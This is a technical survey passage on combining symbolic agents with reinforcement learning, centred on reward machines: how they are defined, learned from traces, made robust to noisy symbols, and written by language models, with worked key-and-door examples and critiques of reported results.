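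Parmiggiani and colleagues tested their agents in a version of Among Us, a video game in which impostors hidden among a spaceship's crew try to kill the crewmates before the crewmates finish their tasks or expose them. They first compared three hand-written strategies for the impostors. The best one killed a crewmate who was alone, but killed in front of witnesses only with a fixed probability. They then set the crew's skill so that this strategy won about half its games, and replaced some of the BDI impostors with Q-learners. They did not use the teacher in these games.

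| Team of four impostors | Games won |
|---|---|
| 4 Q-learners | 17.5% |
| 2 Q-learners, 2 BDI agents | 44.4% |
| 1 Q-learner, 3 BDI agents | 55% |
| 4 BDI agents | 52% |

The Q-learners avoided killing when several crewmates were present, which kept them safe but gave the crew time to finish their tasks. BDI teammates killed earlier and broke up the groups, which gave the Q-learners more chances to act. Parmiggiani and colleagues think the team with one Q-learner did best because that impostor killed only when nobody was watching, so the crew could rarely catch it.

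The drop to 17.5% is large, but the advantage of 55% over 52% may be due to chance. The text does not give the number of games, and a difference that small would need more than 2,000 games per team to reach the usual 5% level of significance. The experiment also compares a strategy the researchers had selected with a learner whose rewards seem to have favoured its own survival over the team's victory. A different reward might have changed the result, so the experiment is weak evidence about BDI agents and reinforcement learners in general.

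### Numeric preferences in Soar

Soar, a cognitive architecture (a general framework for building agents with human-like abilities), uses reward to choose between *operators*, which are roughly its actions. Rules propose operators and can rank one above another. If the rules leave Soar indifferent between several operators, numeric preferences can influence the choice. Reinforcement learning changes only these numbers, so it can refine the programmer's preferences but not override them.

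*Part VII* of the Soar tutorial starts with an agent that can move left for a reward of −1 or right for a reward of +1. Its preferences for the two moves both begin at 0. After one move to the right, the preference for right rises to 0.3, and further runs widen the gap between the two preferences. By default the agent chooses at random 10% of the time, so it still sometimes moves left.

In the tutorial's larger example, an agent has a three-unit jug and a five-unit jug and must get exactly one unit of water into the smaller one. It can fill or empty a jug, or pour from one to the other. It needs a numeric preference for every combination of action, jug and water levels, which takes 3 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 144 rules. A short command generates them from a pattern. When the agent reaches the goal, another rule gives a reward of 10 and stops the run. The agent finds a nearly optimal strategy after about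 five runs.

In the room, the equivalent rule would give a reward of 1 when the door opens, and four numeric preferences would cover the two actions with and without the key. The goal remains a symbolic condition. Like Jason-RL, Soar can count a reward more than once, because it does not remove old rewards automatically. The programmer must ensure that a reward disappears after the decision it belongs to.

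Soar can also use rewards of different sizes, which desire-values in NARS handle badly. *A Cognitive Approach to Real-time Rescheduling using SOAR-RL* (2018) uses Soar to repair production schedules. The reward for each repair is the reduction in lateness, which is negative if lateness increases. Soar's numeric preferences can therefore reflect the difference between saving an hour and saving a minute.

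The drawback is that somebody has to define the reward for each new task. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) notes that computing rewards with rules is convenient and flexible, especially for internal goals, but causes problems when a new task needs new reward rules. The same applies to ACT-R, another cognitive architecture. When ACT-R receives a reward, it updates every rule that has fired since the previous reward.

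### Does the reward become a goal?

ONA receives a success signal as an event and learns rules about what leads to it. In Jason-RL and the Soar examples, the programmer instead starts with a goal and writes a reward to train the agent to achieve it. Bosello and Ricci argue that moving the reward from the environment into the agent separates the agent's desires from its surroundings and lets it define its own goals. This makes the program clearer, since anyone can read the condition that produces the reward. But they also describe the learner as a black box to the BDI agent, and the learner receives only the total reward.

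Jason-RL cannot detect when the declarations for a goal don't match the goal's name, because the name is only a label that links them. Suppose the programmer writes `lamp_lit` instead of `door_open` in the declarations for the goal `open_door`, and makes the lamp switch available as an action. The agent will learn to light the lamp whenever it has the goal of opening the door.

Jason-RL, SafeRLJ and the Soar examples are therefore best described as scalar learners inside a symbolic shell. The shell still lets the programmer add a second soft plan for lighting the lamp without changing the one for the door. It also lets the agent keep a goal after a failed attempt, switch to another plan or drop the goal. But the learner for the lamp starts with no knowledge, whereas ONA could reuse its rules.

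BDI-FALCON, a 2011 hybrid that Bosello and Ricci describe, comes closer to turning success into reusable symbolic knowledge. It has explicit goals and a library of plans. If no plan fits the situation, a neural reinforcement learner suggests the steps. If these succeed, the system stores the starting state, the goal and the sequence of actions as a new plan, and later adjusts its confidence in the plan according to the results. In the room, one success could produce a complete plan for taking the key and opening the door. The outcome becomes a score on a plan, but the goal still exists before learning begins.

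Ricci (2022), in *Go to the Children*, argues that a typical BDI agent follows its plans without modelling why they work, and that a typical reinforcement learner likewise updates its policy without modelling why it received a reward. He proposes that agents instead build and revise causal models of their environment, as children do. In the room, such an agent would learn that the key causes the door to open. Ricci offers this as a direction for research and does not test it.

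Very little research has agents learn their desires. Of the 98 papers that Agiollo and Omicini reviewed, 81 use machine learning to represent beliefs, plan, or both. In the text, they count only six that use it to represent desires, but their table lists 15, apparently because it includes systems that represent desires only implicitly. Just two of the 15 use reinforcement learning, and both concern *theory of mind*, the ability to infer what other agents believe and want.

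Agiollo and Omicini found no paper on learning to generate options, the stage of the cycle that produces desires. For the agent in the room, this would mean noticing that the reward arrives when the door opens and adding "door open" to its desires without a programmer naming that goal. ONA does not do this either, since its designer enters the goal. They suggest that researchers have avoided the problem because learned models are too unreliable for this stage and might propose irrelevant or impossible goals. They recommend combining a model that generates options with a symbolic check that rejects invalid ones.

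## How can a task with several steps be written into the reward?

In Jason-RL, a reward rule can check only what the agent believes at that moment. To reward an agent for reaching the door after picking up the key, the program needs a separate record that the agent picked up the key. A *reward machine*, a small finite-state machine that takes events as input and outputs rewards, keeps this record as part of the reward. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced it in 2018. Their longer paper, *Reward Machines*, refines the definition and adds several learning algorithms.

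### A reward that depends on the past

Suppose the room is a corridor of three cells, with the key in the left cell and the door in the right cell. The agent starts in the middle and can step left or right. A step into a wall leaves it where it is. It picks up the key when it reaches the left cell. Reaching the door with the key earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other step earns 0. The agent observes only its location.

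Stepping right from the middle cell earns 1 if the agent has picked up the key and 0 if it hasn't, so the reward is not Markov if the state records only the agent's location. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier. If the robot's state leaves out earlier requests, it may learn to make coffee all the time or never, depending on how often people ask and how large the penalty is for making coffee.

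### The machine for the key and the door

The designer first chooses a set P of symbols that stand for events. A reward machine over P has five parts:

- U, a finite set of states
- u₀, the initial state, which belongs to U
- F, a set of final states outside U, in which the task ends (F is empty if the task never ends)
- δᵤ, a transition function, which takes the present state and the set of symbols that are true after the latest step, and returns the next state
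- δᵣ, a reward function

The transition function is δᵤ: U × 2ᴾ → U ∪ F, where 2ᴾ is the set of all subsets of P. In a *simple* reward machine, δᵣ takes the same two inputs and returns a number. In the general version, δᵣ assigns each machine state a reward function over the environment's states and actions. This allows a robot to receive a large reward for finishing a lap and a small penalty for every use of force.

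A *labelling function* connects the machine to the world. After each step, it takes the old state, the action and the new state, and returns the set of symbols that are true. The basic theory assumes that it never makes a mistake. In the corridor, P contains "key", which is true when the agent arrives in the left cell, and "door", which is true when it arrives in the right cell. The machine is:

| Machine state | Symbols | Next state | Reward |
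|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no key yet) | key | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (key picked up) | door | end | 1 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

If the agent steps right, left, left, right and right, it reaches the door, the middle, the key, the middle again and the door again. The machine stays in u₀ for the first two steps, moves to u₁ at the key, and gives a reward of 1 only for the second visit to the door.

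The reward becomes Markov once the learner's state includes both the location and the machine state. Ordinary Q-learning then works without any change to the algorithm. With γ = 0.9, its entries settle at these values:

| Location | Machine state | Step left | Step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | u₀ | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Right (door) | u₀ | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Left (key) | u₁ | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Middle | u₁ | 0.81 | 1.00 |

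In the middle cell, the best action is to step left before the agent has the key and right afterwards.

### Learning more from each step

Besides using the machine as a memory, the learner can look up what reward any step would have earned in every other machine state. *Counterfactual experiences for reward machines* (CRM) uses this to turn one real step into several training examples.

Suppose the agent first goes right and reaches the door without the key. It earns nothing, but the table above shows that the same step would have earned 1 in u₁. CRM gives the learner both experiences. With a learning rate of 1, the entry for stepping right from the middle with the key rises to 1 before the agent has picked up the key. When the agent later picks up the key and steps back to the middle, the entry for that step rises to 0.9. Plain Q-learning on the combined state would have to finish the task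 once before either entry could change. Tabular Q-learning with CRM is still guaranteed to converge on the best policy.

CRM works only if the environment behaves the same way in every machine state. Suppose the door is locked, the agent still observes only its location, and the symbol "door open" replaces "door". When the agent tries the door without the key, the door stays shut, and CRM would wrongly teach the learner that trying the door also fails in u₁, where the agent has the key. The formal definition excludes this case by requiring the next environment state to depend only on the present one and the action, so the designer would have to include the key in the environment state.

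Another method, *hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines* (HRM), treats each transition between machine states, such as getting from u₀ to u₁, as a subtask. It trains a separate policy for each subtask, with a bonus for causing the transition, and a higher-level policy chooses which subtask to attempt. This helps when the final reward is very rare, because each subtask has its own reward. However, each policy finishes its subtask as fast as possible, regardless of what comes next. Suppose one key is two steps from the agent and ten from the door, and another is four steps from each. HRM learns to fetch the nearer key and takes 12 steps, although the other route takes eight.

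The third method leaves the learner alone and changes the reward. *Potential-based reward shaping* assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each state and replaces the reward r with

r + γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

This change leaves the best policies the same. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee of this covers potentials that stay fixed, so it does not automatically extend to a machine that the agent revises while it learns.

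*Reward Machines* calculates the potentials from the machine alone, assuming that the agent can make any event happen at will. The best return is then 1 from u₁ and 0.9 from u₀. The potentials of these states are the negatives of these values, and the final state's potential is 0. A step earns 0.09 if the machine stays in u₀ and 0.1 if it stays in u₁, and reaching the door with the key earns 2.

Rewarding the agent for keeping the key resembles the bonus that taught the Jason-RL agent never to open the door. Here it does no harm, because waiting forever with the key is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, which is less than the 2 for stepping through the door from the middle. Shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy that starts from a given state, so it cannot change their order. It can still give odd rewards at individual steps. All final states must have the same potential, so if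 the corridor had a trap that ended the run, walking into it would give a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1.

### What the experiments found

*Reward Machines* tested these methods against a baseline that also received the machine state but made no other use of the machine. In a grid-shaped office, the agent had to deliver coffee and mail or patrol four locations without breaking any decorations. Across 60 runs, CRM quickly learned optimal solutions to all four tasks. HRM learned faster at first but settled on slower routes. The gap was wider in a Minecraft-like grid with ten crafting tasks, where rewards were rarer and plain Q-learning made hardly any progress.

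CRM and HRM each did better on one of two tasks with the Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot. In the first, the robot had to run back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps, with a reward of 1,000 per lap. CRM averaged nine laps and HRM about six, because HRM ran at full speed to each point and overshot it. The baseline was no better than random after 30 million steps. In the second task, the robot had to run through a series of points in one direction, and only the last one gave a large reward. HRM reached it in fewer than 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable and needed 120 in some runs. CRM's method of imagining the robot in other machine states helped little in this task because it rarely produced a reward.

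These comparisons count steps in the environment, and the extra training examples take time to process:

| Domain, several tasks | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Bouncing balls | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |

That extra computation is worthwhile when each step is hard to collect, as it is on a real robot. The experiments include no baseline that replays its own experience equally often, so part of CRM's advantage may come from making more updates. Reward shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in the grid environments but not in the continuous ones.

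*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) replaces the machine's symbols with conditions on the raw state, so no separate labelling function is needed. In a continuous corridor three metres long, "key" could become 0 ≤ x < 1, where x is the agent's position. Krug and Neider tested this in discrete and continuous versions of an office, where the agent had to visit two rooms in order and return to the start, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. Q-learning without a machine did badly, and so did a deep Q-network that saw the last 100 states. With a machine, Q-learning reached the maximum score in the discrete office, and the deep version did well but not optimally in the continuous one.

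Symbolic and ordinary machines gave identical results when run with the same random seed, as Krug and Neider expected, since both describe the same task. The symbolic version is easier to use with standard environments, but it does not learn faster.

### From a formula to a machine

Drawing a machine by hand gets tedious as tasks grow, and a designer may prefer to write a formula. *Temporal logic* adds words about time to ordinary logic. Over a finite history, "eventually A" is true if A holds at the present step or a later one, and "next A" is true if there is another step and A holds from there. "Eventually the key, and after it the door" becomes:

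φ₀ = eventually (key and next (eventually door))

One way to translate a formula is to ask after each step what remains to be satisfied. In the corridor this works as follows:

1. If the step does not bring the key, the whole task remains, so the formula is still φ₀.
2. If the step brings the key, there are two ways to succeed. The agent can reach the door later, or it can start again and satisfy φ₀ from the next step. Any history that satisfies φ₀ includes a visit to the door, so both possibilities reduce to φ₁ = eventually door.
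3. From φ₁, a step that reaches the door leaves nothing to satisfy, and the formula becomes "true". Any other step leaves φ₁.

The three remaining formulas are the machine's states, with φ₀ as u₀, φ₁ as u₁ and "true" as the final state. In automata theory, a state is *accepting* if the history that leads to it satisfies the formula. Adding a reward of 1 for entering the accepting state completes the reward machine.

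The designer can add "and never alarm" to the formula. An alarm then makes the formula permanently false, which leads to a final state without a reward. A "never" condition takes more care than an "eventually" condition because nobody can confirm it until the run is over. That isn't a problem here because reaching the door ends the run.

Short formulas can produce large machines. If the task is to collect ten items in any order, the designer writes ten "eventually" conditions, but the machine needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states to remember which ones the agent has already collected. Gaon and Brafman point out that one of these logics, linear dynamic logic over finite histories, can describe exactly the same patterns as finite-state machines. *Reward Machines* recommends translating different languages into reward machines, as Camacho and colleagues proposed in 2019, so that the same learning algorithms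 work for all of them.

### Learning the machine from experience

A designer who cannot describe the task may still have an environment that rewards it. The agent then has to work out the machine from *traces*, which are records of the symbols and rewards in each run. Suppose it has two:

- door (0)
- key (0), nothing (0), door (1)

A machine with one state cannot reproduce both, because it would have to give a reward of 0 and a reward of 1 for the door, but two states are enough. The learned machine needs no separate final state because the environment ends the run.

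A constraint solver can find the smallest such machine automatically. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes an encoding that extends an earlier method called JIRP. For a fixed number of states, the solver must find where each symbol leads from each state, what reward it gives there, and which state the machine is in at each point of each trace. It must start every trace in the initial state, choose exactly one next state for each symbol, follow those choices along the traces, and match the recorded rewards. If this is impossible, the solver tries again with one more state.

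The smallest machine can still be wrong. The two traces also fit a machine that moves to u₁ when nothing happens, rather than when the agent picks up the key. An agent using that machine would visit the door, step back and return to the door, expecting a reward of 1. It would receive 0 instead, making this trace a *counterexample*. The agent adds the trace to its collection, the solver finds another machine, and the learner resets its Q-table. Further counterexamples gradually rule out the other wrong machines.

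Krug and Neider also use a solver to learn their symbolic machines, including the boundaries in the conditions. In the discrete office, the learned machines gave the correct rewards on every run that could occur. In the continuous office, the boundaries they report for one region were within about 0.002 of the correct values. The user still has to choose the type of condition and how many conditions each machine state can have, although Krug and Neider describe the method as using only the usual states and rewards. They used rectangular regions, which suit an office with rectangular rooms.

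### Asking which histories matter

The solver works with whatever traces the agent produces, whereas the L\* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, selects the histories it queries. A *membership query* tests whether a sequence belongs to the pattern, and an *equivalence query* checks whether a proposed machine is correct. L\* treats two histories as the same machine state until it finds a continuation that distinguishes them. In the corridor, "door" and "nothing" share a state because visiting the door next earns 0 after either one. "Key" needs a separate state because visiting the door next earns 1.

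No teacher is available to answer these questions, so the agent has to answer them by acting. In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Zhe Xu and colleagues (2020) give the agent an artificial reward of 1 for each event it produces in the requested order. If the agent fails to produce the sequence in 500 attempts, the algorithm provisionally answers "no" and corrects the answer if the agent produces the sequence later. For an equivalence query, the agent follows the policy it has learned with the proposed machine until a reward contradicts that machine.

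Xu and colleagues compared their method with JIRP, which also learns reward machines, and with a policy-gradient learner that had access to past states. They ran each method ten times on each of five office and crafting tasks. On four tasks, only their method found an optimal policy within the step limit. On the fifth, it took about 4.0 million steps and JIRP took about 4.5 million, a saving of about 11%. They report that their method converged 88.8% faster than the others even in the worst case, but they seem to have given the ratio of the two step counts, since 4.0 is about 89% of 4.5.

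How well L\* works depends on how easily the agent can produce the histories that the algorithm queries. Gaon and Brafman compared it with *state merging*, which arranges all recorded histories in a tree and then merges branches that do not contradict one another. L\* did much better on a task with no locations, where the agent only had to choose levers in the right order. On a five-by-five grid where moves succeeded only 60% of the time, L\* failed to learn that picking up fruit earned a reward only after the agent had cleaned up all the stains, while state merging came close to the best policy. L\* again did better than state merging when the reward required the agent to take two steps to the right just before picking up the fruit.

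The two studies also used different inputs. The machines in Gaon and Brafman's study read whole environment states, including the positions of stains and fruit, so there were many possible histories to ask about. The machines in Xu and colleagues' study read only a few symbols, and the agent slipped less often. Good symbols may therefore have contributed as much to their results as the choice of algorithm.

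### When the reward is noisy

All these learning methods fail if the same history can lead to different rewards. Suppose opening the door gives a reward of 0.95 in one run and 1.1 in the next. If the symbols in both runs are the same, no ordinary reward machine can match both rewards. If the symbols differ slightly, the solver may add unnecessary states to account for the different rewards.

Corazza and colleagues, who first published a shorter version of this work in 2022, propose a *stochastic reward machine*, which assigns each transition a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. The learner only needs the average of each distribution, since two machines with the same averages have the same best policies. The solver therefore only has to find an average within a known distance ε of every reward that the machine has to explain, rather than match each reward exactly.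 The algorithm then improves each estimate by taking the midpoint between the smallest and largest rewards observed for that transition.

The method requires ε in advance, and the noise must not hide important differences between rewards. For example, a reward that varies between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, and one that varies between 0.1 and 0.2 averages 0.15. With ε = 0.5, the solver could treat them as the same reward and learn the wrong machine.

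In ten runs of a mining task, where gold earned a reward of about 1 and platinum about 1.1, the method found the best policy faster than a baseline that replayed each counterexample 20 times to average out the noise. JIRP ran out of time because it kept trying larger machines. In a farming task, the baseline got stuck because the same run rarely happened often enough to give it five samples. Without noise, all three methods performed equally well, so using the stochastic version seems to do little harm when it isn't needed, at least in small tasks like these.

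### Counting coins and checking every key

A reward machine has a fixed number of states, which limits its memory. Suppose the agent may collect any number of coins and must put the same number into a slot before it goes to the door. A machine with 100 states cannot track every possible number of coins. *Reward Machines* gives counting visits to a state as an example of what these machines cannot express, and leaves machines with external memory to future work.

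A *counter* is the simplest such memory. Each coin raises it by 1 and each payment lowers it by 1, and the door gives a reward only if the counter is back at 0. The machine needs just a few states, however many coins there are. A result by Xu and colleagues implies that if every run has a step limit, an ordinary machine could do the same job with a separate state for each possible count. But that machine would be large and hard to read.

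The counter simplifies the task's description more than it simplifies the learning. The best action still depends on the count, so a Q-table needs a row for every combination of location, machine state and count. CRM would also have to generate counterfactual experiences for each step at every possible count. A learner that can generalise from five coins to six would benefit more from a counter than a table would.

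Conditions on whole groups of objects cause a similar problem. An ordinary reward machine that reads one pick-up at a time needs eight states to check that the agent has picked up all three keys in a room, and a room with four keys needs a new machine. First-order logic can state the condition once as "for every key, the agent has picked it up". Krug and Neider report that the first-order reward machines of Ardon and colleagues use conditions of this kind and therefore often need fewer states. They add that Ardon and colleagues tested the machines only in small, discrete environments, and that a labelling function still has to identify the objects and their properties.

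### Is the machine's state a belief?

The agent cannot observe whether its machine is in u₀ or u₁, but it can keep track of the state because each event changes it in a fixed way, as Gaon and Brafman explain. In this sense the machine state is a belief about progress. State u₁ stands for "the agent has picked up the key and still has to reach the door", which the formula φ₁ also expresses.

The machine's state is a belief about the past, however, rather than the present. If the agent drops the key on its way to the door, the machine stays in u₁ unless the designer has added a transition for dropping the key. The state also has no measure of evidence. In NARS, a doubtful observation of the key would produce a belief with low confidence, while a reward machine either moves to u₁ or stays in u₀.

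A reward machine's accepting state resembles a goal because the designer wants the agent to reach it, but the learner pursues it only through the reward. If one ending gives a reward of 1 and another gives 1.1, the learner weighs the difference against how far away and how risky each ending is. Reward machines therefore preserve the size of a reward, which desire-values in NARS represent poorly.

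The machine also contains no information about how to cause an event. The calculation behind reward shaping comes closest to planning, because it works back from the final state and shows that the key must come before the door. But it treats having the key as something the agent can choose directly. The learner still has to discover by trial and error that stepping left leads to the key.

A planner makes "key in hand" a subgoal because it believes that the door is locked. If it finds the door open, it can walk through without the key. In the reward machine, by contrast, the key is part of the task, so an agent that walks through an open door without it gets no reward. A designer who wants only an open door should leave the key out of the machine, even though the learner then gets less help.

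If the designer replaces the door with a lamp, the learner, unlike ONA, needs a new machine and new values. CRM can train for both tasks at once if it has both machines from the start, because every step provides experience for every state of each machine. *Reward Machines* left open the problem of learning a policy that works for machines the learner has never seen.

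## Where do the symbols come from, and what if they are wrong?

A reward machine can react to "key" and "door open" only if some component decides when they are true. ONA also needs such a component because its goal is an event, and a BDI agent needs one if its reward rules test beliefs. In the three-cell corridor, a labelling function takes two lines of code, since the agent's position determines both symbols. A robot with a camera needs a detector that recognises a key in a gripper, and the detector will sometimes be wrong.

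### The cost of writing labels by hand

Standard reinforcement learning environments return only a state and a reward. Krug and Neider point out that using a reward machine therefore requires adding a labelling function to each environment. The function has to be general enough to serve many tasks and specific enough for the present one, so the designer must either keep extending it or foresee every task. Even a simple Markov reward needs a symbol. If one cell of a grid gives a reward, a reward machine cannot reproduce that reward until the labelling function has a symbol for that cell.

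The NARS experiments had a similar drawback, because the researchers had to choose how to represent the ball in Pong and the angle of the pole for ONA.

### One false report

Suppose the agent in the room with two actions cannot see whether it holds the key, so the machine's state is its only record. The trained agent takes the key in u₀ and tries the door in u₁. If the detector wrongly reports at the start of a run that the agent has the key, the machine moves to u₁ and the agent tries the locked door. No transition leads from u₁ back to u₀, so the agent keeps trying the door until somebody stops the run.

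An agent that is still learning does escape. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the first failure lowers the entry for trying the door in u₁ from 1 to 0.9, and the next lowers it to 0.81. Taking the key now has the higher entry, so the agent takes it. But the entry of 1 was correct for an agent that really has the key, and the faulty detector has caused the learner to replace it with a wrong value.

The opposite error does less harm here. If the detector misses a real key, the machine stays in u₀ and the agent reaches for the key again, so the detector can still detect it on that attempt.

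*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a "naive" method that feeds a detector's best guess into the reward machine as if it were certain. One wrong guess then carries over into every later estimate of the machine's state. In the paper's example, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. It assigns a 60% chance of gold to a cell that holds only pyrite. If the robot digs there, the naive method counts the gold as collected, and the robot can set off for the depot carrying only pyrite.

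### A probability for each machine state

The agent can instead keep a probability for each state of the machine. Suppose that one run in twenty starts with the key already in the agent's hand, and that the detector is right 90% of the time whether or not the key is there. If it reports a key at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

P(key | report) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

Most reports at the start are false because empty hands are so much more common. The agent therefore gives u₁ a probability of 0.32 and u₀ a probability of 0.68. Taking the key first is worth 0.9 in either case. Trying the door first is worth 1 if the agent has the key and 0.81 if it doesn't, provided that it learns from the failure, so on average it is worth:

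0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 0.81 = 0.87

The agent takes the key first. It would try the door first only if the probability of having the key were above 0.47. With the naive method, the false report leaves a trained agent stuck in 9.5% of runs, and its average return is 0.82. The agent that uses probabilities never gets stuck and averages 0.90. With a better detector, one that is right 99% of the time, the same report would give a 0.84 probability of having the key, and the agent would go straight to the door.

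After each later step, the agent can pass the probabilities through the machine:

new P(u) = Σ P(old state) × P(symbols)

The sum covers every combination of old state and symbols that leads to u. Li and colleagues call this *independent belief updating* and show that it can also fail, because a detector's errors are often linked. Suppose a shiny door handle causes the false report, and the agent sees the same handle twice more before acting. The repeated reports add no information, but the update treats each one as another independent 32% chance that the agent has picked up the key, so the probability of u₁ climbs from 0.32 to 0.54 and then to 0.69. The agent now tries the door. When that fails, the update does not lower the probability of u₁ either, because the machine has no transition back to u₀.

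Li and colleagues avoid this by training a model to estimate the machine's state directly from the whole history, which can include the failed attempt and show that the agent was looking at the same thing. They prove that the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process whose hidden state includes the state of the machine. The detector works only from what the agent has already observed, so a good detector makes the best possible behaviour easier to learn but does not change what that behaviour is.

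### Learning a machine from unreliable symbols

The methods described earlier for learning reward machines from traces assume that the symbols are correct. A solver that must fit every trace exactly will add states to account for the detector's mistakes. The stochastic reward machines of Corazza and colleagues tolerate noise in the rewards but not in the symbols.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) handles noisy symbols with a method called Prob-IRM. Each run produces a trace of probabilities, such as "coffee: 0.65". The method samples ten definite versions of the trace, including each symbol according to its probability. A logic-based learner then looks for the reward machine with the lowest score, which is the length of its rules plus a penalty for each version it fails to explain. The penalty is larger for versions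 that come up often, so the learner can ignore a rare detection but not a frequent pattern.

The policy is a neural network that takes the observation and the probabilities of the machine's states as input. At the end of each run, Prob-IRM compares these probabilities with the true outcome, which requires a supervisor who can determine that outcome. When the average mismatch becomes too large, Prob-IRM learns a new machine.

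Parac and colleagues tested this on three errands in randomly generated office grids and on three tasks in which a ball must touch moving coloured balls in a certain order. In the main tests, only the detector for the first required symbol was noisy. The exception was coffee and mail, which can come in either order, so both detectors were noisy. They set the probability that a report is correct to 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8.

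| Method | Office grids | Coloured balls |
|---|---|---|
| Prob-IRM | Solved all tasks, except for a drop on the four-stop route at 0.8 | Solved all tasks at every noise level |
| Learner that assumes correct symbols | Worked without noise, got much worse with it | Worked on two tasks without noise, failed on the third |
| Recurrent network without a machine | Did not reliably solve any task | Slower on two tasks, no progress on the third |

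Prob-IRM performed almost as well as an agent with a correct hand-written machine, although it usually took longer to learn. The noise-unaware learner failed on the third ball task, but this is weak evidence about the effect of noise. Parac and colleagues attribute the failure to their training set-up, which gave that learner so many examples at once that it ran out of time.

A sensor with a correct-report rate of 0.8 is also more accurate than that number suggests. In the example office, coffee is in 2 of 108 cells, so even if a sensor is right at 99% of steps, only 65% of its coffee reports are true. For 80% of them to be true, it would have to be right at about 99.5% of steps. When Parac and colleagues used trained classifiers as detectors instead, both Prob-IRM and the hand-written machine fell short of the best performance.

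Longer tasks are harder still. When reports were right 80% of the time, agents did well on routes with up to three stops, less well with four and very badly with five. If every stop depends on one report, the chance that all are correct is 0.51 for three stops and 0.33 for five, so the learner gets few examples without errors. Learning the machine took less than 1% of the running time on the simple errands, but an average of 27% on the four-stop route at the highest noise level.

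The method can also leave out a step that the environment enforces. If the door opens only for an agent with the key, every successful trace includes the key, and a machine with the single symbol "door open" fits all the traces. It is shorter than the machine with two steps, so the learner selects it. The rewards are still correct, but the agent gets no guidance towards the key.

### Doing without given symbols

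Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines need no labelling function because they test conditions on the raw state. Krug and Neider prove that their learner eventually finds a machine equivalent to the true one if every sequence of states keeps occurring and the chosen type of condition can express the true boundaries. They also prove that the learner reaches an optimal policy when the state space is finite.

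Besides the office, they tested a car in a valley that had to climb the right-hand hill, return to the middle almost at rest, and then climb the left-hand hill. The agents did well but not optimally. The task suits the method because the state already contains position and speed, so "back in the middle and nearly still" can be defined by a range of each. A key in a camera image can't be defined that simply by individual pixels, so a robot would still need a component that turns the image into useful quantities.

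The agent doesn't even need rewards if it can observe an expert at the task. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer both the labelling function and the reward machine's transitions from an expert's choices. They rely on the fact that an expert who acts differently in the same place must be remembering something different.

In the corridor, an expert in the middle cell steps left at the start, but steps right after visiting the left cell. The histories "middle" and "middle, left, middle" must therefore end in different machine states. After "middle, right, middle" the expert still steps left, so this history and "middle, left, middle" must also end in different states. This second comparison counts against a machine that changes state on any return to the middle, which would fit the first comparison alone. The solver searches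 for a symbol for each cell and a set of transitions that together make such histories end in different states.

Shehab and colleagues prove that histories longer than |S| × u² steps add no further constraints, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the largest number of machine states allowed. The corridor has three cells and two machine states, so its limit is 12 steps.

They tested the method on 4 × 4 grids with two tasks: carrying items between two places while avoiding a danger zone, and patrolling four rooms in order. The bound for the patrol is 256 steps, but nine-step histories were enough to recover the correct machine and the correct grouping of cells. The number of histories grows so fast that nine steps already produced 414 million pairs to keep apart, which took about 25 gigabytes. A second version of the algorithm queries the expert only about histories on which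 the remaining candidate machines differ. It needed 0.15 gigabytes for the pairs and about half the time. In its better setting, it found the right answer in 96.6% of 30 trials.

These results depend on knowing exactly how likely the expert is to take each action after any history. With recorded behaviour, those probabilities would be estimates, and a chance difference between two estimates could look like evidence of a different memory. The solver also cannot name the symbols it finds, so even if it groups the right cells as "symbol 2", a person has to recognise that symbol 2 means the key.

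### Language models as authors

Language models can supply names as well as structure. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a written description of the task and an image of the environment. The model writes a reward machine, a labelling function in Python, and an instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up the blue key". A second model criticises the draft, and the two repeat this for several rounds. A person can check the result, but the method does not require it.

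One of their tests, DoorKey, is close to the task in the room. The agent must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, and it gets a reward only at the end. GPT-4o wrote the machine. At every grid size, a deep Q-network that used the machine did better than the same network alone, the network with a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose the actions. On three harder tasks with keys and doors, it was the only method that made any progress. The group also used the method in a Minecraft-like world and on most of a set of robot-arm tasks. Each result is an average of only three runs, but the gap between near-perfect scores and no progress is too large for that to matter much.

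The instructions help train a policy that works for machines it has never seen, a problem that *Reward Machines* left open. The policy receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction, and similar sentences have similar encodings. An agent trained on two tasks solved a third, made up of familiar steps, without further training. This is a single demonstration within one family of grid worlds.

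Creus Castanver and colleagues tested how often open models of various sizes get the symbols right by having them write machines and labelling code for 1,000 grid tasks. Larger models produced fully correct specifications more often. Mistral-Small was better at writing a valid machine than at writing correct labelling code. But another language model judged correctness, so the scores measure agreement with that judge, which came from the same Qwen family as one of the best performers. Measuring the symbols' error rate would require running the code and comparing its output with what happened in each environment.

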